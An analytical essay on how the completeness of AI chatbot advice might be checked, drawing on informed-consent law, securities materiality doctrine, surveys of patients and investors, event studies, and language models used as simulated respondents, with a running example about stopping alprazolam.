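Washington State gives legal weight to the quality of an explanation. A 2012 law allowed the state's Health Care Authority to certify patient decision aids, and it certified the first in 2016. These aids are booklets, videos or websites that describe the options for a particular decision, including no treatment, with the benefits and harms of each. They also help patients work out which benefits and harms matter most to them.

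If a doctor and patient use a certified aid to make a decision together and the patient signs an acknowledgment, a court presumes that the patient gave informed consent. The patient can overcome this presumption only with "clear and convincing" evidence, which is more than an ordinary civil case requires. Experts can review the aid before any patient sees it, but the doctor is still responsible for the conversation and has to notice when a patient differs from the people the aid describes.

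### Research consent and scoring forms

Volunteers in most federally funded US research must receive nine basic elements of information, including the purpose of the study, its foreseeable risks and benefits, the alternatives, and the fact that taking part is voluntary. Nine more apply when relevant, such as the cost to the volunteer. An ethics committee normally reviews the consent form before anyone enrols, so this system largely avoids the problem courts have of judging disclosure only after the fact.

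The list did not prevent long, legalistic forms. When federal agencies revised the rule in 2017, they required most forms to begin with a concise summary of the key information. They also added a general standard to the list, a duty to provide what "a reasonable person would want to have" in order to decide.

In *Instrument for Assessing the Quality of Informed Consent Documents for Elective Procedures*, Spatz and colleagues (2020) also tried to score consent forms for surgery and similar procedures. They identified 53 elements of a good form with the help of patients and their advocates. They chose 15 as priorities, but only eight of these were feasible to measure. After several rounds of revision and training, two raters agreed 92–100% of the time on each item.

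That is far better than the near-chance agreement between the two AI graders in *IatroBench*, but the figures are not directly comparable. Percentage agreement can be high by chance when nearly every form has the same fault. If two raters each marked an item absent from a random 95% of forms, they would agree about 90% of the time. The raters also had only eight items to check, and much of the agreement probably came from dropping the elements that needed more judgment.

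### What the lists have in common

The more developed of these schemes tend to have three parts. An expert body writes a list, following the list gives some legal protection, and a broader duty covers at least part of what the list leaves out. Texas has all three. The SEC has a list and a residual clause but offers less protection, because a company that completes every item of Regulation S-K can still be liable for a half-truth. The safe harbor for Form 8-K protects companies from some honest misjudgments but not from misleading statements.

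The main benefit of a list is that the panel does most of the hard thinking once, before anyone needs the advice. A nurse can compare a Texas consent form with List A in a minute, and a second nurse will almost certainly reach the same conclusion. Patients and doctors can also object to a specific entry, and the panel can change it for everyone. Lists work best for decisions that recur, as Korobkin's account of rules would predict.

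Critics object that lists produce boilerplate, and the growth of Regulation S-K and of research consent forms supports their objection. Each addition seems harmless on its own, and an official who removes an item risks blame if someone later needs it. A presumption makes the growth worse if it rewards people for reciting the list and gives them no reason to avoid adding more.

Lists also miss unusual cases. Ciortea imagines a patient called Paul, who has surgery on a broken wrist and is left with a stiff finger. His doctor had not mentioned this rare risk, and remarks that it should not matter much unless Paul is a pianist, but Paul plays the piano in a local orchestra. A panel could add stiffness to the list for wrist surgery, but it cannot anticipate every circumstance that makes a rare risk important to a particular patient.

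### A list for people stopping alprazolam

A developer could build a similar scheme for one narrow kind of AI advice, such as answers to people who take alprazolam every day and ask about stopping. A panel of doctors, pharmacists and former patients might require every answer to convey four points:

1. Do not stop suddenly.
2. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, which can be life-threatening.
3. The usual approach is to reduce the dose gradually, under a plan from a prescriber.
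4. A seizure or severe confusion needs emergency care.

The panel could also require the chatbot to ask how much of the drug the person takes, how long they have taken it, and whether they have ever had a seizure. A counterpart to List B would prevent some false alarms by naming facts that a checker should never require, such as the drug's price or molecular weight.

An answer that conveyed all four points would be presumed complete. The chatbot's reply in the opening example contains none of them, so it would fail at once. The presumption would lapse if the conversation mentioned anything on a short list of warning signs, such as pregnancy, an earlier seizure or heavy drinking. The checker would then send the answer to a human reviewer or, if none was available, tell the chatbot to ask more questions.

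The residual clause could copy Rule 408 and require any further fact needed to keep the four points from misleading this user. The man in *IatroBench* with ten days of pills left could not find a doctor, so telling him to get a plan from a prescriber would wrongly imply that he had access to one. The answer would also need to explain how he could get a temporary prescription or urgent care. A checker could find this gap by comparing the four points with what he had typed, which is much easier than searching for everything that might matter to him. Checkers would probably still disagree in some cases, but only about the residual clause.

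The panel would have to revise the list as evidence and complaints came in, and someone would have to write another list for each common drug. The checker would also have to recognise when a list applies. For example, a user might ask whether she can drink at a wedding on Saturday if she skips her alprazolam tablets this week. She is asking about alcohol, but she plans to stop alprazolam suddenly, and a checker that used the list only for questions about stopping the drug would miss that.

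## Surveys and experiments on what investors and patients find important

Both legal tests depend on what matters to the recipient, although panels and regulators can decide what goes on a list. Researchers have tried to find out what matters to investors and patients by asking them directly. The results help show whether people agree about what is material and whether judges can predict their answers.

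### Statements that judges called immaterial

In *Is Puffery Material to Investors?*, Padfield tested five optimistic statements from four lawsuits in which federal appeals courts had used the puffery doctrine to rule them immaterial as a matter of law. In early 2007 Padfield described the companies under false names to 202 people in Ohio, mostly law and business students, and presented each statement as additional information. They answered yes or no to whether they would consider it important in deciding whether to buy the company's shares. Only 45 of them, 39 students and six law professors, had ever chosen a share or bond for themselves, and Padfield counted these as reasonable investors.

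| Statement | Investors who found it important |
|---|---|
| An annual report expects growth of 10% to 30% a year | 38 of 45 (84%) |
| Demand for a key product is exceeding expectations | 28 of 45 (62%) |
| A merger is going faster than expected | 24 of 45 (53%) |
| The company believes earnings can keep growing faster than sales | 21 of 45 (47%) |
| The company feels very good about its robust growth | 15 of 45 (33%) |

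The judges had been confident that investors would ignore such talk. One court wrote about the growth forecast, "No reasonable investor would rely on these statements." Another said the market dismisses remarks like the one about demand as "pure hype".

The respondents also disagreed with each other. Two of them picked at random would have given the same answer about the growth forecast 73% of the time, but only 49% of the time about the merger, which is roughly how often two coin tosses would match. A completeness check that relied on one person's opinion would be unreliable for statements like these.

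The survey has serious weaknesses. It had only 45 respondents, and they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true share of people who consider the least popular statement important could be anywhere from about 21% to 48%. Padfield also acknowledges that there was no control question about a plainly trivial statement, so some respondents might have said yes to anything. Someone can also consider a forecast important without relying on it. The law professors initially answered a second version of each question, which asked whether the statement would significantly alter the total mix. Padfield dropped this version because respondents found it confusing, so the Supreme Court's wording may need to be reworded before it is given to a checker.

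Even so, judges should dismiss a claim early for immateriality only if reasonable minds could not differ, and it is hard to call a third of the respondents unreasonable. The same survey could hurt an investor at trial, where the company could point out that two-thirds found the statement unimportant. Courts routinely accept surveys in false advertising cases, but Padfield could not find a securities case in which investors had offered one like this.

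### How large a gain or loss has to be

Researchers can also ask investors for a number. In *Asymmetric investor materiality and the effects of disclosure*, Doxey, Hatfield and colleagues (2020) told non-professional investors about an event that caused a company either a gain or a loss of the same size. Some participants also saw the materiality threshold the company's auditors used, which was either high or low.

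Participants who did not see the auditors' materiality threshold set lower thresholds than auditors typically use, and set them lower for bad news than for good. Auditors calculate one threshold for both, according to *Discrepancies Between Financial Statement Users' Materiality and Audit Materiality*, which appears to be an earlier report of the same experiment. When participants saw the auditors' threshold, the thresholds they stated no longer differed between good and bad news, but their investment decisions still did.

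A checker that copied these investors would need a lower threshold for losses than for gains. It might require an answer to mention a likely loss of $100 but not a likely saving of $100. Its designers would also have to choose between copying what investors said and what they did. The main weakness of this evidence for testing completeness is that participants reacted to news they had received, and they might judge a missing fact differently.

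*The effect of audit materiality disclosures on investors' decision making* (Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 246 professional investors in the United States and Britain, recruited through an online survey company. Each played the manager of a fund that owned 3% of a fictional toolmaker, and could change this stake to anywhere between 1% and 5%. The auditor's report gave a materiality threshold of either 4% or 10% of pre-tax income, or no threshold. A higher threshold normally means that auditors do less work and may miss larger errors, so investors should prefer the lower one, all else equal.

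Disclosing the threshold made no significant difference to participants' decisions. Those who saw the 10% threshold chose slightly larger stakes on average (3.50%) than those who saw the 4% threshold (3.28%). Two follow-up experiments with 91 British professionals tested whether investors understood the threshold. Fewer than 10% answered the questions about it consistently with auditing theory.

The participants' own thresholds averaged 9.84% of pre-tax income, about twice the usual 5%. This figure deserves little weight, because they answered on a scale from $0 to $58 million and their average of $28.58 million is close to the midpoint. Only 25 of the 246 participants saw no threshold, so the main comparison could also have missed a small effect.

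Investors had asked for this information. Christensen and colleagues note that, while regulators were revising the audit report, surveyed investors supported more disclosure about materiality. In *Materiality*, a paper for the CFA Institute (an association of investment professionals), Singh and Peters (2015) similarly report that investors see no obvious amount of immaterial information in financial statements. The experiment shows that people can ask for a fact and then misread it. It does not prove that the threshold is useless to investors, because a fact can be material without changing a decision.

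### What patients say they want

In *Informed consent, shared-decision making and a reasonable patient's wishes*, James, Eakins and Scully (2019) surveyed three groups of Americans: 76 student nurses, 63 people who train health professionals, and a national sample of 1,067 adults. Respondents imagined waking up in a large teaching hospital after an emergency the night before, in stable condition but possibly needing more procedures. They rated how much they would want each of ten things, from 1 ("definitely no") to 5 ("definitely yes").

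In the national sample, average scores ranged from 3.98 for a daily chance to review and add to one's own medical record to 4.60 for information about recovery, pain and restrictions after the procedure. Treatment options, the surgeon's skill and the cost fell in between. The two smaller groups gave every item a higher average score than the national sample did.

The main weakness of James and colleagues' study is its choice of questions. Many came from patient advocates who had bad experiences in hospital, and some were worded in a way that invited a yes. For one question, James and colleagues told people that drugs are about twice as likely to cause serious side effects when doctors prescribe them for an unapproved use, then asked whether they would like to know if they were getting a drug for such a use. They also left out topics that most patients would obviously not care about, so they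 could not have found the limits of what a reasonable patient wants to know.

Hammami, Al-Jawarneh and colleagues (2014), in *Information disclosure in clinical informed consent*, gave 30 items to 470 patients at a specialist hospital in Saudi Arabia who had recently had a procedure or would soon have one. The share who agreed that doctors should disclose an item ranged from 98.0% for major benefits to 50.5% for the name of an assistant or trainee. A checker that required every item that a majority wanted would therefore require all 30, including the alternatives available anywhere in the world (55.0%). The researchers recruited patients in the waiting areas of one hospital, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

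The most recent survey has a much better sample. *Pre-procedural disclosure of potential diagnostic errors in radiology* (Kwee, Ongena and colleagues, 2026) uses September 2022 responses from 1,524 adults on a panel designed to represent the Dutch population. Each person read up to four short descriptions of a sick patient who needed a CT scan that might produce an incorrect finding. The researchers varied the patient's age and the risk of error, and assigned the descriptions at random.

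Overall, 88.4% of the answers agreed with the statement "I would want to be informed". Agreement was 95.1% when the risk of error was below 5%, and 80.9% when it was below 0.1%. People took the risk into account, but reducing its upper limit fifty-fold lowered agreement by only about 14 percentage points. The main weakness is that respondents did not have to spend the time and attention that a real warning takes.

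An inclusion criterion has to exclude something, and these answers exclude almost nothing, because people sensibly say yes to a fact when they give up nothing to get it. Suppose the probability in the earlier formula for the legal tests is the share of people who want the fact. If the threshold θ is 0.5, all the Saudi items and all the Dutch risk levels pass. If θ is 0.9, a doctor must mention an error risk below 5% but not one below 0.1%. A developer cannot determine from the surveys which θ to choose.

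### Questions that let people say no

People disagree more when a survey offers them a real choice. Yek, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Defining reasonable patient standard and preference for shared decision making*, interviewed 364 patients before surgery at Singapore General Hospital and asked how much they wanted to know about the risks of anaesthesia:

- 40.7% wanted to know all possible risks.
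- 20.1% wanted only the dangerous ones.
- 19.8% wanted only the common ones.
- 2.7% wanted both the common and the dangerous ones.
- 16.8% did not want to know any.

Adding up the relevant answers shows that 63.5% of patients wanted to hear about dangerous risks and 63.2% about common ones, but only 43.4% asked for both. A checker that took a majority vote on each kind of risk would require both, so its list would be longer than most patients wanted.

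Yek and colleagues also asked which complications patients wanted to hear about in more detail. Heart attack was the most common answer (59.3%), followed by death (53.8%) and stroke (52.7%). A doctor would have to explain all three in detail if θ were 0.5, but none of them if it were 0.6. The survey used a convenience sample from one clinic, and patients who declined more detail may still have wanted a brief mention. Still, a threshold of 0.6 is hard to defend, because it would let an anaesthetist skip over the risk of death.

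The answer options in a survey seem to affect how much patients say they want to know. In *Patients' Experience on Practice and Applicability of Informed Consent*, a survey of people who used traditional healers in South Africa, 81.4% wanted to know all the risks, 16.3% wanted to know none, and only one person chose "some of the risk". In Singapore, where the questionnaire named particular kinds of risk, about 43% chose something between all and none. The two groups differ in many other ways, but so few people may have chosen "some" in South Africa because the option was too vague.

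According to the Health Research Authority's *Establishing the threshold of material risk*, researchers in Glasgow planned to ask patients how rare a complication must be before they would not want to hear about it, and to repeat the question for complications ranging from minor ones to death. An ethics committee approved the study in October 2017, but the results do not appear to have been published. Doctors have answered a similar question. In *Anaesthetists' and surgeons' attitudes towards informed consent in the UK*, more than half of each group favoured disclosing major risks of at least 1 in 1,000, and 70% favoured disclosing minor risks above 1 in 20. Most of the Dutch respondents wanted to hear about a risk below 1 in 1,000, but that was the risk of a wrong scan result, which is not necessarily a major harm.

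A developer could get more useful answers by making people choose among facts. Suppose a survey shows people who take alprazolam 15 facts about stopping it and lets each person keep only five. The list would include the drug's molecular weight as a control. If 10% of people kept the molecular weight, the developer would know to distrust any fact with similar support. The limit of five is still a kind of threshold, but it corresponds to the length of an answer, which a developer has to decide anyway.

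The developer would also have to decide whom to ask, because a list based on one country's survey could suit users elsewhere badly. In the American survey, women and older people wanted more information. In Saudi Arabia, men wanted more than women on eight of the 30 items, and women did not want significantly more on any. In Singapore, younger and better-educated patients wanted more. In the Netherlands, age, sex and education made no significant difference.

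### Overload and hindsight

Surveys that ignore the effort of reading extra facts cannot show when those facts do harm. An experiment could, by giving people either a short or a long answer containing the same vital fact and testing whether they noticed it. Most of the evidence is less direct. In a dissertation on company reports, Dadduzio (2019) found some evidence that immaterial disclosure is associated with more volatile share prices and larger gaps between buying and selling prices. This is consistent with investors struggling to process long reports, but companies that are hard to value may also write more. In the focus groups reported in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, physicians worried that a duty to disclose every use of AI could overwhelm patients, and one participant asked whether surgeons would also need permission for each type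 of suture.

In the experiment by Christensen and colleagues, investors saw a short, simplified set of accounts and still did not use the auditors' threshold consistently, so information overload was probably not the cause. Shortening an answer will not help if readers do not understand what remains.

Hindsight is another problem, because a missing warning looks more important after the harm has happened. Hammami and colleagues found that patients who had already had their procedure favoured disclosing major risks more strongly than those who were still waiting, with averages of 1.28 and 1.64 on a scale where 1 means "strongly agree". This is only weak evidence of hindsight bias, because the two groups contained different people, and those still waiting may have preferred not to think about the risks. A direct test would be to show two groups the chatbot's reply about alprazolam, tell only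 one that the woman later had a seizure, and ask both whether the reply was complete.

Hindsight can also make confused investors look foolish to judges. Padfield quotes the legal scholar David Hoffman, who argues that judges find it hard to empathise with these investors because they read the disclosures afterwards, with lawyers' briefs that explain everything clearly. Developers who add facts to a list in response to complaints face a different hindsight bias, because they know about the bad outcome behind each complaint, which can make the omission look worse. They could reduce this bias by having people rate the proposed fact without hearing about the complaint.

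### What people want or what they should want

Padfield's conclusion that judges are bad at predicting what investors find important assumes that judges are supposed to predict this. "Reasonable" can be read descriptively, as what ordinary people actually find important, or prescriptively, as what they would find important if they decided well. Padfield explicitly takes the descriptive view, and Hammami and colleagues hold that the reasonable patient standard "can only be defined empirically". A judge who takes the prescriptive view could accept all the numbers in Padfield's table and still argue that 84% of the respondents were too trusting.

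The best argument for the descriptive view is that disclosure law should protect people as they are. Padfield cites Margaret Sachs, another legal scholar, who points to a case in which a court held that a promised return of 2,400% a year was material. A savvy investor would have dismissed the promise, so a test based on savvy investors would have made it immaterial and helped the person who made it. Hoffman similarly objects that courts that equate reasonable behaviour with rational behaviour may penalise investors for being ordinary.

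The descriptive view also has awkward results. If most patients in a town wanted to know their surgeon's religion, a purely descriptive test would make it material, while a prescriptive test could exclude it. People can also care too little about something important. Over 20 years, $20,000 grows to about $53,100 at 5% a year, but to about $43,800 if a fee reduces the growth to 4%. Many people might not care about a 1% fee, but an adviser who left it out would be hiding a cost of more than $9,000. A later section covers general experiments on reasonableness by Jaeger and Tobia.

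On the descriptive view, a good survey nearly settles what a completeness check should require. The developer would survey the chatbot's users, choose θ, and repeat the survey as the users change. On the prescriptive view, a survey is only evidence. It can show that experts have misjudged what readers already know or how they interpret a statement, but someone still has to decide what readers ought to consider and defend that decision.

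The two views would often produce the same list of facts. People about to stop alprazolam would surely want to know about seizures, and they should. The views differ on facts such as the fee, which people may undervalue, and the trainee's name, which half the Saudi patients wanted but many doctors might consider trivial. A cautious developer could require every fact that either view would include. But the survey would then have to make people choose between facts, because otherwise nearly every fact would be required.

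## What verdicts, court opinions and share prices show about the tests

Records of decisions by judges, jurors and investors show how predictable the legal tests are in practice. Those decisions are made with money at stake, whereas people who answer a survey lose nothing by calling a fact important.

### How often judges call an omission immaterial

Federal judges in the Second Circuit often rejected claims as immaterial themselves in the decades after *TSC*, even though that case left most questions of materiality to juries and many lawyers assumed such rulings were rare. Hoffman (2006), in *The "Duty" to Be a Rational Shareholder*, examined 472 opinions from the Second Circuit and the federal trial courts under it, dating from *TSC* to November 2004. In 44% of the 385 opinions with a clear holding on materiality, the court held at least one claim immaterial as a matter of law. In suits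 by private investors, the figure was 51%.

These percentages count opinions rather than claims, so they probably overstate how often judges reject any given claim. If every opinion covered three claims, and judges independently rejected 18% of claims, about 45% of opinions would reject at least one. Even so, 44% is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges reject claims only in rare and obvious cases.

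Hoffman also recorded the reasons judges gave. The table covers the opinions that found something immaterial, some of which gave more than one reason.

| Reason | Share of these opinions |
|---|---|
| The matter was too small or too unlikely | 34.3% |
| Investors could work out the consequences themselves | 33.0% |
| Warnings elsewhere offset an optimistic statement | 20.1% |
| The information was already public | 14.8% |
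| The statement was puffery | 13.6% |
| Investors should have read the other disclosures | 10.7% |

In one case, investors alleged that an energy company had inflated its revenue by $217 million through sham trades. The judge dismissed the claim because the amount was only 0.3% of total revenue, despite evidence that the share price fell when the allegations became public.

The overall rate of immateriality findings did not change significantly over the period, but Hoffman argues that judges' reasoning shifted from case-by-case judgment to fixed categories. Judges increasingly relied on puffery and on the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which warnings can cancel out a misleading forecast. Both doctrines depend mainly on a document's wording, and judges tended to use them together and early in a lawsuit.

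The evidence for this drift is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Of the eight types of reasoning Hoffman tested, only "bespeaks caution" clearly changed over time (p < 0.001). Puffery had a p-value of 0.08, above the 5% level he cites as the usual requirement.

A program could apply such categories just by searching for cautious words. Hoffman objects that the categories also make fraud easy, because a company can pair any doubtful forecast with a warning. A chatbot could do the same without any intent to deceive. If the reply about alprazolam had ended with "Talk to your doctor before changing any medicine", a checker that accepted general warnings might have passed it, and the woman would still not have known about seizures.

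### Whether the choice of medical test matters

Some US states use the patient test and others use the professional standard, so the two can be roughly compared. *Geographic Variation in Informed Consent Law* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2007) analysed 714 jury verdicts on informed consent from 25 states between 1985 and 2002. In its main comparison, of 555 verdicts about undisclosed risks of surgery, patients won 27% of cases in states with the patient test and 17% in states with the professional standard.

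Juries in the first group of states do not seem to have been more generous to patients in general. In other malpractice cases, patients won 36% of the time in the first group and 37% in the second.

The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. They were about 0.37 under the patient test and 0.20 under the professional standard, a ratio of about 1.8. Studdert and colleagues gave each state equal weight and adjusted for the size of the risk, the severity of the injury and other differences between cases, which raised the odds ratio to 2.15. The 95% confidence interval was 1.32 to 3.50, so the effect is unlikely to be zero but could be modest or very large.

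The states did not choose their tests at random, and a test that favours patients may encourage lawyers to bring weaker cases. Still, this is good evidence that the wording of an inclusion criterion affects results. A developer who chose between the two tests would be deciding how much a chatbot must disclose.

A patient can lose even when the jury considers the risk material, because jurors may believe that the doctor did mention it or that the patient would have had the operation anyway. The patient's odds of winning were 44% lower when the doctor insisted that the warning had been given. Training a completeness check on verdicts would therefore mix judgments about materiality with judgments about credibility and causation.

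### Risk, severity and the surgeons who rated them

Patients won 43% of cases when the risk was about 1 in 10, but only 10% when it was about 1 in 5,000. The severity of the injury had no detectable effect on whether they won (odds ratio 1.02, interval 0.68 to 1.55).

This is surprising because the *Canterbury* court told judges and juries to consider both. Jurors may have neglected severity, but there are other explanations. Studdert and colleagues grouped injuries into three broad levels, and only 6% of cases were in the most severe level. Lawyers may also take minor-injury cases only when the rest of the case is strong, which would hide an effect of severity.

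Four surgeons had rated the risk and severity in these cases, and a second surgeon independently rated 65 of them. Agreement was 0.68 for severity but only 0.28 for risk on weighted kappa, a measure that gives partial credit for near misses and equals 1 when the ratings match perfectly.

The surgeons chose from six levels of risk: 1 in 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000. They gave the same level in 42% of the repeated cases and were one level apart in another 42%. In the remaining 11 cases they were at least two levels apart, so one estimate was at least ten times the other. The estimates varied this much even though the surgeons had instructions to consult the medical literature about unfamiliar risks.

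An error of this size could easily reverse a verdict based on expected cost. In the earlier example of a private credit fund, the chatbot had to mention a 10% chance of losing $4,000. If a second checker put the chance at 1%, the chatbot could leave the risk out under either threshold. A developer could reduce this disagreement by giving every checker the same published risk figures.

### Disputes that never reach a verdict

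Court records omit most disputes. Studdert and colleagues cite estimates that only 5–15% of malpractice claims end in a verdict, and most of the rest settle or fail before then. An omission that causes no harm usually leaves no record. If the woman had stopped taking alprazolam without having a seizure, she would probably never have learned that the reply was incomplete.

Disputes missing from the record may also differ from the recorded ones. Defendants have a reason to settle when an omission is plainly material, and few lawyers will sue over a plainly trivial one. George Priest and Benjamin Klein, whom Hoffman cites, argue that courts are therefore left with the close cases. If so, two checkers would agree more often on ordinary advice than judges and juries do on litigated omissions. Hoffman doubts that this theory predicts much about a single element of a claim, such as materiality.

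Bismark, Gogos and colleagues (2012), in *Legal Disputes over Duties to Disclose Treatment Risks to Patients*, examined more ordinary disputes, using the files of an Australian insurer and a state complaints office. Among nearly 10,000 malpractice claims and serious complaints, they found 481 disputes about informed consent. Only 45 of these (9%) were disagreements between doctor and patient about whether a risk should have been disclosed. Most of the others were about what the doctor had said, or whether the undisclosed risk had caused the harm.

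A chatbot's conversation log would settle most disputes about what it said. The remaining disputes would be harder because they would be about whether the chatbot should have said more.

In 18 of the 45 cases, the doctor argued that the risk was too rare to mention. The doctors did not appear to share a threshold for "too rare". One had not warned that a skin cream could cause rosacea, which happens to more than 1% of users. Another had not warned that an antibiotic could cause hepatitis, a risk below 0.01%. Bismark and colleagues expected the rarer risks in this group to be more severe, but found no such pattern. They did not judge which side was right, so these cases don't show what the law required.

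In 11 cases, the doctor said a more general warning had covered the risk. One patient heard that phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, could cause allergic reactions, but not that it could cause Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe reaction that left him blind. A checker would need instructions on whether "allergic reactions" counts as mentioning this risk, because a checker that accepted any related phrase would pass a warning that gave the patient no idea he could lose his sight.

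Five outcomes, however, accounted for 38 of the 45 disputes: further surgery, chronic pain, a poor cosmetic result, impaired sight or hearing, and infertility or sexual dysfunction. Louisiana's list of severe outcomes does not name chronic pain or further surgery, so a panel could use dispute records like these to find gaps in its list.

### How an event study works

In securities cases, lawyers can also use share prices as evidence. If enough informed investors trade a company's shares, the price should move when they learn something important. An event study tries to separate the effect of that news from the price's ordinary movements.

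Suppose a company worth $1 billion fails to disclose that its largest customer is leaving. Its silence produces no visible reaction, so an expert has to study the day the news comes out:

1. *Expected return.* The expert uses earlier trading days to estimate how the share normally behaves. It usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market. The market rises 1% on the day of the news, so the expected return is 1.2%.
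2. *Abnormal return.* The share actually falls 2.3%. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one, or −3.5%.
3. *Significance.* On ordinary days, the abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2%. Under the usual 95% standard, a result is significant only if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, which here means a move of more than 3.92%.

The expert would report no statistically significant effect, although the company lost $35 million more in value than expected.

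Some judges have treated the absence of a price change as proof that a fact was immaterial, which can defeat a claim, but Hoffman found this reasoning only rarely. A fall in price doesn't establish that a fact was material, as the case of the energy company's investors shows. Courts generally treat the market's reaction as relevant but not decisive.

Price evidence became more important after the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Halliburton II*. Investors in a class action usually rely on a presumption that the market price reflected the company's misstatement, so they need not prove that each of them read it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Is the Event Study Methodology Reliable In Securities Litigation?* (2015) explains that the decision allows companies to rebut this presumption early in the case by showing that the misstatement did not affect the price. Both sides typically use event studies to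 argue whether it did.

### Why a flat share price proves little

Suppose losing the customer reduces the company's value by 3%. With random daily movements of 2%, the study would detect this only about 32% of the time. Academic researchers often avoid the problem by averaging over many companies. With 100 similar and independent events, the random movement in the average would shrink to 0.2%, and a 3% effect would be obvious. A lawsuit usually concerns only one company, so the 95% standard usually produces "a very high frequency of false negatives", according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Event Studies in Securities Litigation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016).

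The 95% standard also comes from academic research, not law. *Power and Statistical Significance in Securities Fraud Litigation* argues that the standard does not match legal standards of proof, since civil cases generally require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Experts still usually apply it to share prices, although the Supreme Court rejected a similar cut-off for materiality in *Matrixx*.

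The same weakness exaggerates the effects that a study does detect. In the example, a true fall of 3% counts as significant only if chance pushes the measured fall beyond 3.92%, so every significant estimate of the fall is at least 30% too large. This bias works against defendants, and *Bias-Corrected Estimation of Price Impact in Securities Litigation* (Dove, Heath and Heaton, 2019) proposes corrections for it.

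Even a perfectly precise study would miss some material facts. *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* points out that prices respond only to unexpected news. If a company falsely confirms what investors already believe, the price should not move, even if the lie is important. An event study also has trouble separating the effects of several pieces of news released together. For example, the fall in Macquarie's share price does not by itself show how much of the drop was due to the sulphur limit. A price change also does not show that investors reacted sensibly, so event studies fit the descriptive reading of "reasonable" better than the prescriptive one.

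### Modelling what investors already know

To estimate the total mix for each company, a program needs some model of what investors have already read. Costello, Levy and Nikolaev built language models for this purpose in *Uncovering Information* (2024). They trained a model from scratch on company filings from before 2007, then made a separate copy for each of 500 companies and trained it further on that company's own filings. From 2007 onwards, they used each copy to measure how surprising each new filing was, then trained the copy on that filing before the next one arrived, so the models never used information from the future.

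The surprise of a word (or part of a word) is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to it given the preceding text. With natural logarithms, a word with a probability of 0.5 scores about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 scores about 4.6. Averaging the scores within each sentence or document shows which are most surprising. In an Apple filing of January 17, 2007, the model scored a sentence mentioning the launch of the iPhone and Apple TV highest, above passages such as those on record revenue.

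But Apple had unveiled the iPhone at a public event eight days earlier, so investors already knew about it, whereas the model was given only filings.

Costello and colleagues compared their scores with the size of abnormal returns, regardless of direction. They report that the move on the day of a Form 8-K filing was 17.9% larger than average for the least surprising tenth of filings and 98.6% larger for the most surprising tenth. Alpha Architect (2026), an investment firm's blog, reports 24.2% and 106% from a later version of the study.

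Surprise therefore tracks price reactions, but only loosely. For Form 8-K filings, the statistical model explained 0.30% of the variation in daily price moves without the scores and 1.2% with them. For annual and quarterly reports, the share rose from 6.5% to 6.9%. These percentages are low partly because the data included the ten days before and after each filing, when prices moved for other reasons. Even so, the scores would be a poor way to decide whether any single fact is material.

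The most useful result for completeness checks came from models trained only on annual and quarterly reports. Their training data left out news from other filings, so they scored that news as surprising when a company repeated it. The filings they scored as most surprising had slightly smaller price reactions than those they scored as least surprising. A checker with an incomplete record of what someone knows can therefore rank facts in the wrong order.

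A developer could adapt the method to advice by scoring each sentence of a drug's label against what the user has already said. The warning about seizures should score high for the woman who threw away her tablets, and lower for the man in *IatroBench* who had already mentioned the danger. But the drug's molecular weight would also score high for both of them, because the method estimates only what is new to someone. The checker would still need a separate measure of importance.

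### Advice without a share price

Share prices combine many people's decisions about the same company. One woman's decision to stop taking alprazolam has no market price, so a developer cannot run an event study on the advice she received.

The nearest substitute would be an experiment on users' choices. A chatbot could mention a fund's 1% fee to a random half of the people who ask about it, and the developer could compare how many in each half invest. With thousands of users, the developer could detect even a small difference, which avoids the main weakness of a single-company event study. But it would be hard to justify hiding the fee from half the users, and indefensible to hide a seizure warning. For serious risks, developers would have to use hypothetical decisions, which brings back some of the problems of surveys. Comparing choices would also miss material facts that people weigh carefully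 without changing their minds.

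## Language models as stand-ins for the reasonable person

A developer could learn whether a seizure warning matters to people by hiding it from simulated respondents, which are language models prompted to answer as ordinary people would, instead of from real users. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) cites a 2004 estimate that each survey costs the US federal government $65,000, while a model can answer thousands of questions for a small fraction of that. If simulated respondents judged importance as people do, they could supply the probability in the earlier formula for the reasonable investor test, and a checker could consult them before anyone acted on the AI's answer.

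### An early simulated investor

*Materiality in Focus* (Keener, Harris and colleagues, 2024), presented at the SEC in March 2024, models the reasonable investor. The researchers prompted ChatGPT with a description of Warren Buffett's approach to investing and an auditing standard's description of financial statement users as people who know something about business and accounting and study the statements with reasonable diligence. Statistical software then produced a network linking investors' traits, goals and biases to the risks they face.

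The slides show no comparison with real investors or decided cases, although they describe a case that would have been a good test. A fraud analyst at the bank Capital One used customers' card purchases to predict retailers' revenue and traded on the results. The data covered at most 4% of any one company's purchases, but an appeals court held in 2017 that this information significantly altered the total mix. A simulated Buffett might agree with the court, but few small savers invest like him. By choosing which investor to simulate, whoever writes the prompt also chooses one of Rose's candidates for the reasonable investor.

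### Model sessions as experimental subjects

Arbel saw two problems with simply asking a model what is reasonable. The model may have memorised legal textbooks, and it may give whatever answer the question seems to invite. His method relies on the fact that a model reached through a programming interface normally remembers nothing from one session to the next. Applied to the chatbot's reply about alprazolam, it would work like this:

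1. *Separate sessions.* The developer opens 1,000 sessions and treats each as a different person.
2. *Random assignment.* Half the sessions see the reply with the seizure warning, and half see it without. No session knows that the other version exists, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit the comparison.
3. *Personas.* Each session plays a particular person. One of Arbel's is Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner who leans Democrat and has a high school education.
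4. *Comparison of shifts.* Every session rates how likely it would be to stop the tablets that evening. The developer looks at the difference between the two groups and ignores the raw scores, because a model's 6 out of 10 may not mean the same as a person's.

Arbel counts a model as aligned with people if its answers shift in the same direction as theirs. He tested this by repeating three published human-subject experiments on up to eight models from 2025.

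The method guards against invited answers better than against memorized ones. The human experiments were published before these models were trained, so a model that had memorized their findings could reproduce the direction of a shift without capturing how ordinary people judge. Arbel concedes that he cannot completely rule out such leakage.

### Negligence

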